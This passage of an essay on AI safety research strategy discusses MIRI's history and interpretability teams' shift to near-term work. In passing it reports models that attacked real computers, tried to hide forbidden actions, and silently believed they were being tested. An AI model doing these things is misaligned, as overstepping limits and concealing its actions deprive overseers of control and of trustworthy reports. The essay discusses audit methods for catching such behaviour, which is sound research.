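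In the terms used above, MIRI was betting that τ would be close to 1. Some of its ideas lasted. For example, safety researchers still use the word "corrigible" for an AI system that accepts correction. But developers train today's models with methods that owe little to MIRI's mathematics. MIRI added an agenda based on machine learning in 2016 and started further lines of research in 2017. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on those, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

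This history is a poor test of early entry, though people sometimes take it as a warning against working on AI safety too early. MIRI's researchers weren't working on a method that developers were about to adopt, so they had no defaults to influence. The history is better evidence that high transfer isn't enough. A result can apply to every possible system and still be of little use to the people building one. Theorists with no system to test also had few ways to find out which of their problems would matter in practice.

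Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved in the opposite direction. It used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, built by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing how models think. His reasons were mostly practical. Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been thinking. Written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's thinking, since Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve much more without it than earlier Claude models could.

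The change reduces the team's exposure to uncertainty about paradigms, though Lindsey didn't present it as a response to that uncertainty. By Gott's rule, an advance as large as the LLM has a 14% chance of arriving within 18 months and a 53% chance within ten years. A long project tied to the details of today's models runs a serious risk of finishing after they have been replaced, while a short one will usually have been worth the effort by then.

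The team had already developed a method that quickly proved useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained much of the information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method could partly make up for the loss of readable reasoning, but both copies start out as language models, so researchers would have to redesign the method for a world model that can't produce text.

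Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published the same day, Nanda (2025) cited an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

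Both decisions make sense for teams inside companies that release new models every few months, but they may be less good for the field if everyone makes them. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for understanding whole networks is much better than he had feared. When he first studied the last layer of an older image network, he could make sense of almost none of its units. After engineers made ordinary improvements to the architecture to help networks learn, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He called his view a working hypothesis. If it is right, changes of architecture can make systems easier to understand as well as harder, and two of the best-known teams have cut back on long-term work just as it became more promising. If that work has diminishing returns, their cutbacks make the next researcher to take it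 up more valuable.
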